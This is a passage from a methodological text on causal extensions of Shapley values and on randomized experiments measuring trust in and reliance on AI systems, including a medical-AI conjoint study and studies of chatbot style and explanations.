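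*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a drawback of dropping symmetry with a small model. The model predicts 1 if exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no answers is yes, and 0 otherwise, so its average prediction is ½. Either answer alone is uninformative, so whichever is added second gets all the credit. For a prediction of 1, the ordinary calculation gives each answer ¼. If a researcher declares that the first answer precedes the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets ½, even if the first has no influence on the second.

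### Changing the value function

Heskes and colleagues allow every order and change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] - E\bigl[f(X)\bigr].$$

Janzing and colleagues start from the same formula, but their intervention changes only the number given to the model, so the other answers stay the same. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the attitude itself. They fill in the unknown answers with what people would answer if someone had changed the known attitudes from outside. The result depends on the causal graph.

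| Assumed relation | Asymmetric credit to enjoyment | Causal credit to enjoyment | Change in prediction if enjoyment rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment causes benefit | $0.8e$ | $0.4e$ | 0.8 |
| Benefit causes enjoyment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A third factor causes both | $0.4e$ | 0 | 0 |
| Each influences the other | $0.4e$ | $0.4e$ | 0.8 |

The last row assumes that the two attitudes have reached equilibrium, so that changing one changes the other by as much as their correlation predicts. In every row, marginal SHAP assigns enjoyment a value of 0 and ordinary conditional SHAP assigns it $0.4e$.

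All four rows use the same survey answers and the same model. They differ only because of the graph, which the researcher has to supply. The third row shows the main reason to prefer causal Shapley values to asymmetric ones. Neither attitude comes before the other in that row, so the asymmetric method gives the same values as conditional SHAP, which credits enjoyment with an influence it doesn't have.

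Heskes and colleagues also compared the methods on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. One day in October 2012 and one in December 2012 had almost the same temperature (about 13°C) and similar predicted rentals. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, while the asymmetric method put most of the weight on the season. Causal Shapley values fell in between, reflecting that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

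### Half an effect

Even if enjoyment does cause benefit, enjoyment's causal Shapley value is only half of its effect, because in half of the orders benefit is fixed before enjoyment, and fixing enjoyment then changes nothing.

The share shrinks further if the survey also asks about a step between enjoyment and seeing AI's benefits. Suppose enjoyment makes people curious about AI, and curiosity leads them to see its benefits. Enjoyment then gets credit only in the third of the orders where it comes before both of the others, so its value falls to 0.27 per unit. A second intermediate question would lower it to 0.20, even though the effect of enjoyment is 0.8 in every case.

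Asymmetric values avoid this for enjoyment but give benefit less credit. Their mean absolute values are 0.64 for enjoyment and 0.48 for benefit, whereas causal Shapley gives 0.32 and 0.58. The two methods therefore rank the attitudes in opposite orders, although they use the same model and the same correct graph. Changing benefit directly would move the prediction by 1 per unit, so here the asymmetric values rank enjoyment first even though its effect is smaller.

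A researcher who trusts the graph could get the effect size without either method. The value function for enjoyment alone, $v(e) = 0.8e$, is already the effect of setting enjoyment to $e$, before the Shapley calculation averages it with other quantities.

### Credit for arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object that earlier methods can give a cause more credit only by giving its effects less. Their method, *Shapley Flow*, gives credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the variables. It starts with every variable at a background value, such as the average, and follows one path at a time from a root cause to the prediction, updating each variable on the way. It credits the resulting change in the prediction to every arrow on the path, and averages over the possible orders of visiting the branches.

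If enjoyment causes benefit, then for the earlier respondent with $b = 0.5$ and $e = 1.5$, the arrow from enjoyment to benefit gets 1.2 (0.8 × 1.5). An arrow from all other causes of benefit gets −0.7, and the arrow from benefit to the prediction gets the sum of the two, 0.5. Dividing by the respondent's answers gives 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8 for enjoyment and 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for benefit, which are the correct effects on the prediction.

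A graph method can give effect sizes when the relationships are linear. In tests on linear models, Wang and colleagues found no error in Shapley Flow's direct or indirect effects, while the other methods had average errors of 0.6 to 1.5 on the indirect effects. But the tests supplied the graph, so they didn't check whether anyone could have found it. When relationships are curved or variables interact, an arrow's credit is again an average over orders.

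In Wang and colleagues' health data, conditional SHAP, which doesn't use a causal graph, gave one 40-year-old's age a credit of −0.26 towards the predicted risk of death, as if being 40 instead of 35 were protective. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40, so learning the true age lowered the prediction. The asymmetric value was +0.16, but to calculate it, Wang and colleagues had to draw a complete causal graph of the 18 measurements, and they call their graph an oversimplification.

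### Effects on the prediction and effects on trust

All the methods so far explain a model's output, and changing an answer can change the output without changing anyone's trust. In the earlier case, trust raises use but use has no effect on trust. The model predicts trust from use, $u$, as $f = 0.4u$. Intervening on use changes this prediction, so causal Shapley credits use with $0.4u$. This credit doesn't describe an effect on trust, even if the graph among the predictors is correct.

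Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, proposed do-Shapley values, which replace the model's output with the outcome, $Y$:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] - E[Y].$$

Here, AI use gets a value of zero. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) prove in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* that a variable gets zero if it isn't a direct or indirect cause of the outcome. A reworded trust question would also get zero, as long as the researcher recognized the rewording and didn't draw the question as a cause of trust in the graph.

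The method requires a known graph that includes the outcome. It allows hidden common causes only if the effects can still be worked out from the observed data, a condition called identifiability. Parafita and colleagues train one model of the whole causal system and simulate the interventions in it, because a separate calculation for every group of predictors quickly becomes impractical as predictors are added. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that identifiability only needs to be checked for each predictor on its own, so 20 predictors require 20 checks instead of about a million.

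This makes do-Shapley easier to use, but a trust researcher may not need it. Anyone who can calculate do-Shapley values can already estimate how much changing each predictor by itself would change trust. A company choosing what to work on would probably prefer those estimates to shares of a prediction. The shares are more useful for dividing responsibility among several causes that act together.

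### Breakfast and diabetes

Giving zero credit to every variable the outcome causes is unhelpful for diagnosis, where symptoms are often the best evidence. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) is designed to credit informative symptoms but not predictors that only help to interpret them.

In their example, a blood glucose reading depends on diabetes and on how much carbohydrate the patient ate at breakfast, and breakfast has nothing to do with diabetes:

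$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrate} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}.$$

In the example, the rate of diabetes is 15% and the standard deviation of the noise is 10. For a patient with a reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is about 66% if their carbohydrate intake was 60, but below 2% if it was 90, because breakfast then explains most of the reading. A good model uses this, so ordinary Shapley values associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes. Statisticians call this collider bias, where two causes become associated once we know their common effect.

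The cc in cc-Shapley stands for causal context. The method observes the predictor in question but sets the others by intervention:

$$E\bigl[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\bigr] - E\bigl[Y \mid do(S)\bigr].$$

Setting a patient's glucose from outside would break its link to diabetes and breakfast. Carbohydrate intake would then give no information about diabetes, so it gets zero credit, while glucose keeps its credit.

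The earlier example of the employer's requirement, $r$, has the same structure, because trust and the requirement both raise use. The best linear model predicts trust as $0.48u - 0.19r$.

| Method | Credit to requirement | Credit to use |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 0 | $0.48u - 0.19r$ |
| Causal | $-0.10r$ | $0.48u - 0.10r$ |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | $0.44u - 0.10r$ |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |

Neither predictor affects trust, and only do-Shapley gives both zero. Causal Shapley makes the requirement look harmful, and Martin and Haufe find that it does the same to carbohydrate. cc-Shapley correctly gives the requirement zero but gives use a large positive value. That is reasonable because use is a symptom of trust, but it isn't a reason to promote use. The cc-Shapley values also don't generally add up to the prediction, because the calculation for each predictor treats that predictor differently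 from the others.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight predictors. They compared a predictor's weight by itself with its weight once a second predictor was included. When the second was mostly a common effect, observing it often changed the weight a lot, but setting it by intervention did not change the weight. In a simulated diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values linked a high body mass index to a lower risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley corrected the sign. For the linear systems, a LiNGAM-type algorithm recovered the graphs from the data alone. However, such algorithms work well when the noise is non-normal, and these systems were designed to have non-normal noise.

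### Learning the graph from the answers

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tries to learn the graph from data. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between two variables if they are independent once some of the others are known. PC finds some of the directions by looking for common effects and leaves the other links without arrows. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the effects in every graph that remains possible. Causal SHAP then calculates interventional Shapley values, weights each by the size of the predictor's estimated effect on the outcome, and rescales them to add up to the prediction.

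In one simulation, smoking and stress both raised the risk of lung cancer and made people drink more coffee, but coffee had no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a value of exactly zero, while Kernel SHAP, a widely used version of ordinary SHAP, gave it 1.95. Causal SHAP's values for smoking and stress were very close to the benchmark, but the benchmark was also calculated with SHAP, using a reduced set of predictors. In a second simulation, Causal SHAP gave sleep duration a value of 2.24, below the benchmark of 3.64.

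The true effects in the real medical data were unknown, so Ng and colleagues added predictors in each method's order of importance and measured how well a model predicted at each step. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and conditional SHAP 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP scored 0.6271 and Kernel SHAP 0.6263. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs (about 0.02), and a method can score well on this test by ranking good predictors highly, whether or not they are causes.

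The rescaling step can also badly inflate the values. Suppose enjoyment causes benefit, trust equals benefit, and the algorithms get all of this right. A respondent with $b = 0.15$ and $e = 1.5$ has causal Shapley values of 0.6 for enjoyment and −0.45 for benefit. Multiplying these by their weights, 0.8/1.8 and 1/1.8, gives 0.267 and −0.250. These add up to only 0.017, so the method multiplies both by 9 to match the prediction of 0.15, which gives 2.4 for enjoyment and −2.25 for benefit.

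Discovery worked in the simulations partly because smoking and stress were independent. The PC algorithm infers direction from the pattern produced by two independent causes of the same effect. Attitudes to AI mostly correlate with each other, so this pattern will be rare. If enjoyment affects trust only through benefit, three graphs fit the data equally well (enjoyment → benefit → trust, enjoyment ← benefit → trust, and enjoyment ← benefit ← trust). With correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 along the chain, the effect of enjoyment on trust is 0.48 in the first graph and zero in the other two. Causal SHAP uses the mean effect, which would fall between zero and 0.48 and so be wrong whichever graph is true.

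Measurement error is another problem. Suppose the first graph is true, but answers to the benefit question correlate at only 0.8 with people's real perception of benefit. Enjoyment and trust should be independent after controlling for the real perception, but controlling for the noisy answers leaves a partial correlation of 0.26, which is easy to detect with 1,000 respondents. The algorithm would then keep a direct link between enjoyment and trust that doesn't exist.

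The PC algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and no loops. General enthusiasm and the tendency to agree with statements are both hidden common causes, and there is a loop if trust raises use and good experiences of use raise trust. Ng and colleagues plan to replace the PC algorithm with one that allows for hidden variables. That would help with the hidden causes but not with loops, and it would probably leave even fewer arrows in the graph.

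### What a zero means

A predictor with a credit of zero may still have an effect. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which a predictor can be irrelevant. The model may not use it, it may be unrelated to the outcome, it may add no information beyond the other predictors, or changing it may not change the outcome. If training raises trust only through expected benefit, it adds no information once expected benefit is known, but changing it would still change trust.

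A predictor's causal Shapley value is zero if changing the predictor never changes the expected prediction, whichever other predictors have already been set. But the value can also be zero because contributions cancel, so a zero doesn't show that the predictor has no effect. Suppose enjoyment raises benefit by 0.8 per unit, and the model is now $f = b - 0.4e$, perhaps because enthusiasts know more about the faults of AI. Raising enjoyment by one unit then raises the prediction by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Enjoyment contributes $0.4e$ when it is set before benefit and $-0.4e$ when it is set after. These average to zero for every respondent, so enjoyment would come last in a ranking by causal Shapley values.

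Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that such cancellation is common. It must be nearly exact to produce a zero, but partial cancellation is enough to lower a real cause's rank.

The reverse error is also possible, where a feature with no overall effect on the prediction gets a nonzero causal Shapley value. The employer's requirement has a direct weight of −0.19, which exactly offsets what it adds to the prediction by raising use, but its causal Shapley value is $-0.10r$.

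*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit scores of men only. It turns down Alice, whose credit is bad, without looking at her score. SHAP divides the blame about equally between her sex and her credit, since either fact is enough to predict the rejection. Similarly, someone who refuses to ride in any car without a steering wheel may never have considered such a car's safety rating, but SHAP could still attribute half of that person's distrust to a low rating.

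Raskutti and colleagues also point out that the statistical and causal meanings agree when researchers assign a predictor at random, as with the use case in the Finnish study. Such a predictor is unrelated to the outcome if and only if it has no effect on the outcome.

### What a researcher has to know first

The best argument for graph-based methods is that, as Wang and colleagues point out, existing methods already rely on implicit causal assumptions. Someone who reads a marginal SHAP ranking as a list of effects is assuming that no attitude influences another. Drawing a graph makes that assumption visible, so others can dispute it. Bucur (2025), who co-wrote *Causal Shapley Values*, recommends using causal information whenever it is available, even if the graph is only partial.

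Using a causal graph could help considerably with experiences that come before attitudes. In the earlier automated-vehicle example, the ride's total effect on trust was 0.4, but marginal SHAP used a weight of only 0.1. Causal Shapley would give the ride 0.25, and the asymmetric method would give it the full 0.4. Kaufman and colleagues advised giving experience low priority, and an asymmetric ranking might have changed that advice. However, the asymmetric value would be too high if enthusiasts are more likely to take rides.

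*shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, calculates both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, so software is no longer much of an obstacle. For both, the user groups the predictors and puts the groups in causal order. For causal values, the user must also specify whether the predictors in each group correlate because of a common cause.

Age and gender can safely go first in the causal order, and education can probably go before opinions about AI. After that, a typical trust survey has a long list of attitudes that nobody knows how to order, so they end up in a single group. Within that group, causal Shapley treats the attitudes as marginal SHAP would if the researcher specifies that a common cause explains their correlations, and as conditional SHAP would if the researcher specifies that they influence each other. The choice of value function now depends on a factual question about the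 attitudes, which is an improvement, but the researcher can't answer it from the survey. Both specifications may also be partly true, and the software accepts only one per group.

The researcher also has to decide where trust belongs in the causal order. Causal and asymmetric Shapley values need a graph of the predictors only, so they don't reveal whether trust causes some of them. do-Shapley and cc-Shapley need a graph that includes trust and every arrow into and out of it.

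A researcher who can't settle these questions can repeat the calculation for each plausible graph and publish all the results. In the example with benefit and enjoyment, enjoyment's causal credit would range from zero to $0.4e$, and readers would see that the survey doesn't determine it. A predictor that ranks high under every graph is a better candidate for an experiment, although all the graphs could be missing the same hidden cause.

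## Randomised experiments on trust and reliance

An experiment can test whether something affects trust without a causal graph of the attitudes, because researchers randomly assign what each person sees. They can't randomly assign attitudes, so they can only randomize a feature of a system, or what people read about it, and then see whether trust changes.

### A choice between two visits

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a medical facility photographs the rash and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of visits, for a total of 36,000 visits. For each pair, they chose the visit they preferred, briefly explained why, and rated how much they would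 trust each diagnosis from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal).

Six features of the visits varied at random: the AI's performance compared with that of doctors, the presence of a clinician, information about the AI's training data, approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), certification by the Mayo Clinic, and certification by the local hospital.

Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. They usually report average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define as

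$$\tau = E\bigl[\bar{Y}(\ell, A_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, A_{-j})\bigr].$$

Here $\ell$ is the version of feature $j$ being studied, such as "clinician present", and $\ell_0$ is the baseline, such as "no clinician". $A_{-j}$ is all the other features, and $\bar{Y}$ is the probability that people choose a visit with a given set of features. The AMCE is the average change in that probability when feature $j$ changes from $\ell_0$ to $\ell$ and the other features stay the same.

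Because the features vary independently, the AMCE of a clinician can be calculated as the share of visits with a clinician that respondents chose, minus the share of visits without one that they chose. A regression gives the same result for all the features at once. It doesn't assume that the features' effects on people's preferences are additive, but it does assume that earlier pairs don't affect later choices and that a visit's position on the screen doesn't matter.

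| Feature | Baseline | Effect on choice (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 | 31.0 to 33.9 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 | 23.4 to 26.2 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 | 17.7 to 20.5 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 | 17.3 to 19.5 |
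| Representative training data | No information | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.1 |
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 7.8 | 6.8 to 8.8 |

Bracic and colleagues found that including a clinician raised the chance that respondents chose a visit by 18.4 percentage points, though they write that respondents were 18.4% more likely to choose it. Respondents always choose half of the visits they see. If half of the visits include a clinician, respondents choose about 59% of those and 41% of the others, so a visit with a clinician is about 45% more likely to be chosen.

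The effects on trust were similar. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reports that the largest was 0.68 points on the five-point scale, again for an AI that outperforms specialists compared with one that is worse than a general practitioner. Wighton gives no interval for this effect, but the interval for choice allows a rough estimate. A choice coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, and ratings from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of at most 2. The interval for trust should therefore be at most about four times as wide as the one for choice, or roughly 0.62 to 0.74.

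Choice and trust differed clearly in only one comparison. An AI as good as a general practitioner attracted respondents about as much as a clinician's presence did, but raised trust more. The close match elsewhere may be partly because respondents rated trust just after choosing a visit and explaining why, and may have wanted their ratings to agree with their choice.

### What SHAP would show

If a researcher trained a model on these choices and calculated SHAP values, marginal and conditional SHAP would agree, because the features are independent of each other. No hidden confounder could distort the values, so they would describe real effects of the features on choice.

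Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP could still mislead someone deciding what to change. If the effects simply add up and each level of a feature is equally common, a clinician's presence has a SHAP value of +9.2 points and a clinician's absence −9.2, so the mean absolute SHAP is 9.2. The four levels of AI performance have SHAP values of −19.1, 0, 5.7 and 13.4, which gives a mean absolute SHAP of 9.6. The two features would therefore rank almost equally. The AMCEs would be more useful for the decision because they show that replacing the worst AI with the best one has an effect of 32.5 points, against 18.4 for adding a clinician.

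### Real effects in imaginary visits

The visits each respondent saw were chosen at random, as were the use cases in the Finnish survey, so differences between respondents can't explain the effects. Construct overlap isn't a problem either, because the features aren't the respondent's own answers. We can safely conclude that adding a clinician to the description raised people's stated trust.

Bracic said in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* that the study's advantage is that it captures choices, not only what patients say is important. This improves on asking people what would make them trust AI, but the choices were still hypothetical. Respondents saw six facts about each visit in a short table, whereas real patients rarely learn any of them. Respondents also had little reason to doubt that an AI was "better than a specialist", though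 they might well doubt the same claim from its manufacturer.

Every visit involved AI, so the choices don't show how many people would prefer a visit without it. The results may also differ between a suspected cancer and a rash.

An AMCE can also hide differences because, as *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out, it averages over both respondents and the other features. For example, respondents were about equally likely to choose an AI trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy people and one whose training data they knew nothing about. It may be that nobody cared about the difference, that some people disliked the biased data while others were glad of the disclosure, or that many assumed undisclosed data are biased anyway.

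Bracic and colleagues say their design can't assess combinations of approvals. This seems too pessimistic if they randomized the approvals independently. Each of the four combinations of FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification would then appear in about 9,000 visits, enough to estimate, to within about 2 percentage points, how much the effect of one depends on the other.

### From a feature to an attitude

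A clinician's presence might raise trust because patients expect the clinician to catch mistakes, or because they prefer talking to a person. A second AI that checks the first might help if patients want mistakes caught, but probably not if they want to talk to a person. The experiment measures the clinician's effect on trust but doesn't show which attitude explains it.

Respondents also infer things that a description leaves out. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, give the example of voters who guess a candidate's party from the candidate's race. Similarly, people who read only that the FDA has approved an AI may infer that it is accurate. Bracic and colleagues stated the AI's performance separately, so their respondents had less need to infer it. A hospital that displays an approval notice without performance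 figures might see a larger effect than they found.

If the experiment gives different results with and without the performance figures, the difference may not be due to perceived accuracy, as Aklin and colleagues explain. In a constructed example, approval raises trust only if the AI performs poorly.

| | Trust if the AI performs poorly | Trust if the AI performs well |
|---|---|---|
| Not approved | 2.5 | 3.0 |
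| Approved | 2.8 | 3.0 |

If participants are told the performance, and it is good half the time, approval raises trust by 0.15 on average. Suppose instead that participants don't know the performance, and think it has a 20% chance of being good without approval and a 40% chance with it. Their average trust is 2.60 without approval and 2.88 with it, an effect of 0.28.

The effects in the two experiments differ by 0.13. The change in belief alone raises trust by only 0.10 without approval (0.2 × 0.5) and 0.04 with it (0.2 × 0.2). The rest of the difference arises because approval matters more for poor systems, and people who have to guess how well a system performs think poor performance is more common than it was in the first experiment.

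Aklin and colleagues propose a further experiment in which other respondents read the same descriptions and guess a fact they leave out, instead of making a choice. They tried this with candidates for mayor. Race strongly affected votes through the party people assumed the candidate belonged to, while the effect of political experience was mostly direct. A trust researcher could similarly ask people to guess an AI's accuracy. The method still relies on assumptions about mediators that randomisation can't guarantee.

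Messages pose a similar problem, because a text meant to change one attitude usually changes several. Suppose trust rises by 0.5 for each point of perceived benefit and falls by 0.5 for each point of perceived risk. A message about benefits raises perceived benefit by 0.3 points but also lowers perceived risk by 0.2, so trust rises by 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. A researcher who attributes the whole rise to perceived benefit would estimate its effect at 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.83 per point, instead of the true 0.5. Measuring perceived risk as well would reveal this error, but the message may also have changed attitudes the study did not measure.

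### Personalization and warmth in a chatbot

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, randomized the style of an AI assistant. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to read about Harborview, a fictional city planning an automatic flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommend a budget to cover the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and afterwards decided again.

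The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. For about half of the participants, it explained these arguments with analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. Independently of this, about half got a warm assistant that praised their questions and used emojis.

After their second decision, participants rated two kinds of trust on a seven-point scale. Emotional trust meant feeling comfortable about relying on the assistant, and competent trust meant thinking it honest and unbiased. Yazan and colleagues counted participants as relying on the assistant if they first approved the budget and then rejected it.

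| Assistant | Emotional trust | Competent trust | Switched from approval to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.60 | 5.09 | 60% |
| Personalized | 4.44 | 4.80 | 54% |
| Warm | 4.56 | 4.87 | 58% |
| Personalized and warm | 4.47 | 4.79 | 56% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For trust, the published standard errors rule out large gains. The 95% interval for personalization's effect on competent trust is about −0.46 to 0.06, and the interval for warmth's effect on emotional trust is −0.27 to 0.33.

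The evidence on reliance is less precise. Among people who first approved the budget, 55% of those with a personalized assistant switched, compared with 59% of the others. The interval for this difference is about −15 to 8 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 5 points in either direction.

Style did affect how persuasive the assistant was, but a friendly, personal tone did not make it more convincing. Confidence in the experts fell by an average of 11.5 points among people who talked to the plain assistant, but only by 4 to 8 points in the other groups.

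Personalization also changed more than Yazan and colleagues intended. It made the neutral assistant seem warmer (4.73 versus 4.24 on a seven-point scale) and its answers about 21 words longer and easier to read. If trust had risen, these unintended changes would have made it difficult to say why.

People with higher competent trust were more likely to reject the budget, so trust could help predict reliance. But they rated their trust after deciding, and some may have given higher ratings because they had just followed the assistant's advice. People who said they knew more about AI had lower competent trust in the assistant but relied on it more. A survey that ranks the predictors of trust can therefore be misleading about reliance, even about whether a predictor is associated with more or less of it.

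### More trust and fewer correct judgements

Harborview's budget had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people relied on the assistant too much. Overreliance is easy to check for when the right answers are known.

Suppose an AI is right in 60 of 100 cases. A user accepts 42 of its right answers and 16 of its wrong ones. The user correctly rejects the other 24 wrong answers, so 66 of the user's judgements are correct. The company then makes a change to the system that increases people's trust in it, and the user accepts more right answers and more wrong ones.

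| | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Total accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 42 | 16 | 58 | 66 |
| After | 54 | 34 | 88 | 60 |

With $W$ for the number of wrong answers the AI gives, and $A_R$ and $A_W$ for the numbers of right and wrong answers the user accepts,

$$\text{correct judgements} = W + A_R - A_W.$$

After the change, the user accepts 12 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so six fewer judgements are correct. The user now does no better than someone who accepts everything. A company that measured only trust or acceptance would probably call the change a success.

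In Lee and See's terms, the user's trust has lost resolution. Before the change, the user accepted 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. Afterwards, the user accepted 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, a gap of 5 points.

The same change could help if the AI were more accurate. If the AI were right in 90 of 100 cases and the four acceptance rates stayed the same, correct judgements would rise from 69 to 82.5. Assuming that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the change does harm only if the AI is right in fewer than about 69 of 100 cases. Questions about attitudes cannot show whether a system's accuracy is above or below that threshold.

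People can also misjudge many answers even if they accept as many as the AI gets right. If the AI gets 60 of 100 answers right, someone who accepts 60 at random will on average accept 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. They will also reject 16 wrong answers, so only 52 of their 100 judgements will be correct.

### Measuring trust and accuracy together

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured both trust and reliance in one experiment. They gave each of 162 people 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. To judge each answer, participants were randomly given either the full article, the three most relevant passages, or an explanation written by a language model.

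| Supporting information | Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | Answers accepted | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 4.1 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three passages | 4.3 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% |
| Explanation | 5.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it. Per 100 answers, people with an explanation accepted 86.5, so $A_R + A_W = 86.5$, where $A_R$ and $A_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers they accepted. They judged 80.8 answers correctly, either by accepting a right answer or by rejecting one of the 30 wrong ones, so $A_R + (30 - A_W) = 80.8$, or $A_R - A_W = 50.8$. They must therefore have accepted about 18 of the 30 wrong answers.

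Explanations raised trust by more than a point, but people who had them accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. Most answers were right, and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those, so total accuracy fell by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant. People with explanations also took 25 seconds per answer instead of 46. Accuracy fell mainly on answers that summarized or listed several facts, which are harder to check.

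This doesn't show that explanations always have this effect. Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify each answer, even the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check it. Explanations that give the case for and against an answer might do better. The researchers also replaced participants who appeared not to have used the supporting information, so the groups may differ slightly if one type of information discouraged more people from using it.

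If a researcher added the type of support to a model of trust in this experiment, SHAP would attribute higher trust to the explanations. This causal interpretation would be correct, because participants were randomly assigned to receive them. But a company that added such explanations to raise trust would also make its users worse at spotting errors.

Judgements may also improve without any change in trust. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked people to sort legitimate emails from fraudulent ones. Most had the assistance of an AI that was right about 8 emails in 10. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw which features it had detected, such as time pressure. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the features judged 68% of emails correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Trust in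 the AI did not differ significantly between the two groups. The difference in accuracy only just reached significance, and a second study, on telling two sparrow species apart, did not clearly replicate it.

### What a survey would have to measure

SHAP values can be used to study calibration only if the survey outcome depends on whether the AI is right. Respondents would need to judge a particular system's answers, some right and some wrong, and the researcher would record how many of each they accept. A suitable outcome is the percentage of right answers a person accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept. In the 100-case example, this score falls from 30 to 5.

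A researcher could then train one model to predict acceptance of right answers and another to predict acceptance of wrong ones. The first prediction minus the second estimates how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones. Because Shapley values are additive, a predictor's SHAP value for this difference is its SHAP value in the first model minus its SHAP value in the second, as long as both use the same value function. If optimism about AI adds 5 points to someone's predicted acceptance of right answers and 12 points to their predicted acceptance of wrong ones, its SHAP value for the difference is −7. In a model of trust, the same optimism would probably have a positive SHAP value and so look worth encouraging.

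Such a survey would have to be long. A person who accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones in the long run has a true score of 40. With five answers of each kind, chance alone gives their measured score a standard deviation of about 28 points, and with 20 of each kind it is still about 14. If people's true scores vary with a standard deviation of 15, even a perfect model could explain only about 22% of the variance in measured scores with the shorter test and 53% with the longer one. This is less of a problem in an experiment, because comparing whole groups averages out much of the noise.

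Asking people how much they trust each answer is not a substitute for recording their decisions. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, to judge AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The clinicians trusted the wrong ones less, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected about 16% of the right ones, including cases where they didn't record a decision in time.

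The clinicians' general trust in AI, rated beforehand, was not clearly related to their trust in the individual recommendations. Each additional point of general trust was associated with 0.07 points more trust in a recommendation (95% interval −0.11 to 0.26). The model also included their intention to use AI, which did predict trust in the recommendations and probably overlaps with general trust, so the model may not have separated the two associations well. With 68 people, this is only weak evidence that general trust ratings do little to predict trust in specific cases.

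Even with a good measure of calibration, the survey data would still be observational. Choudhury and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that clinicians with more than 10 years of experience distinguished more sharply between right and wrong advice in their trust ratings. SHAP might therefore rank experience high. But clinicians who stay in the profession that long may differ from those who leave, so the ranking wouldn't show that experience itself improves calibration.

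### Using a ranking to choose what to test

A SHAP ranking can still help researchers decide which experiments to run first. For example, a researcher might have 20 candidate attitudes, four of which affect trust, and a budget for five experiments. Five attitudes chosen at random would include one of the four on average. If the top five in the ranking include three of them, the researcher would test three times as many real causes by following the ranking, even if the SHAP values are wrong about the size of every effect.

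Before choosing experiments, researchers should remove questions from the ranking that nearly repeat the trust question and treat strongly correlated attitudes as one candidate. They should include experiences such as a ride or a training course even if these rank low, because they may act through other attitudes. Researchers then need something to randomise for each candidate. If fear of losing control ranks high, they could give some participants, chosen at random, a car with a stop button. Kaufman and colleagues drew design advice from their ranking, such as telling riders about reductions in crashes. Researchers could test that advice by giving accurate crash figures to a random half of riders.

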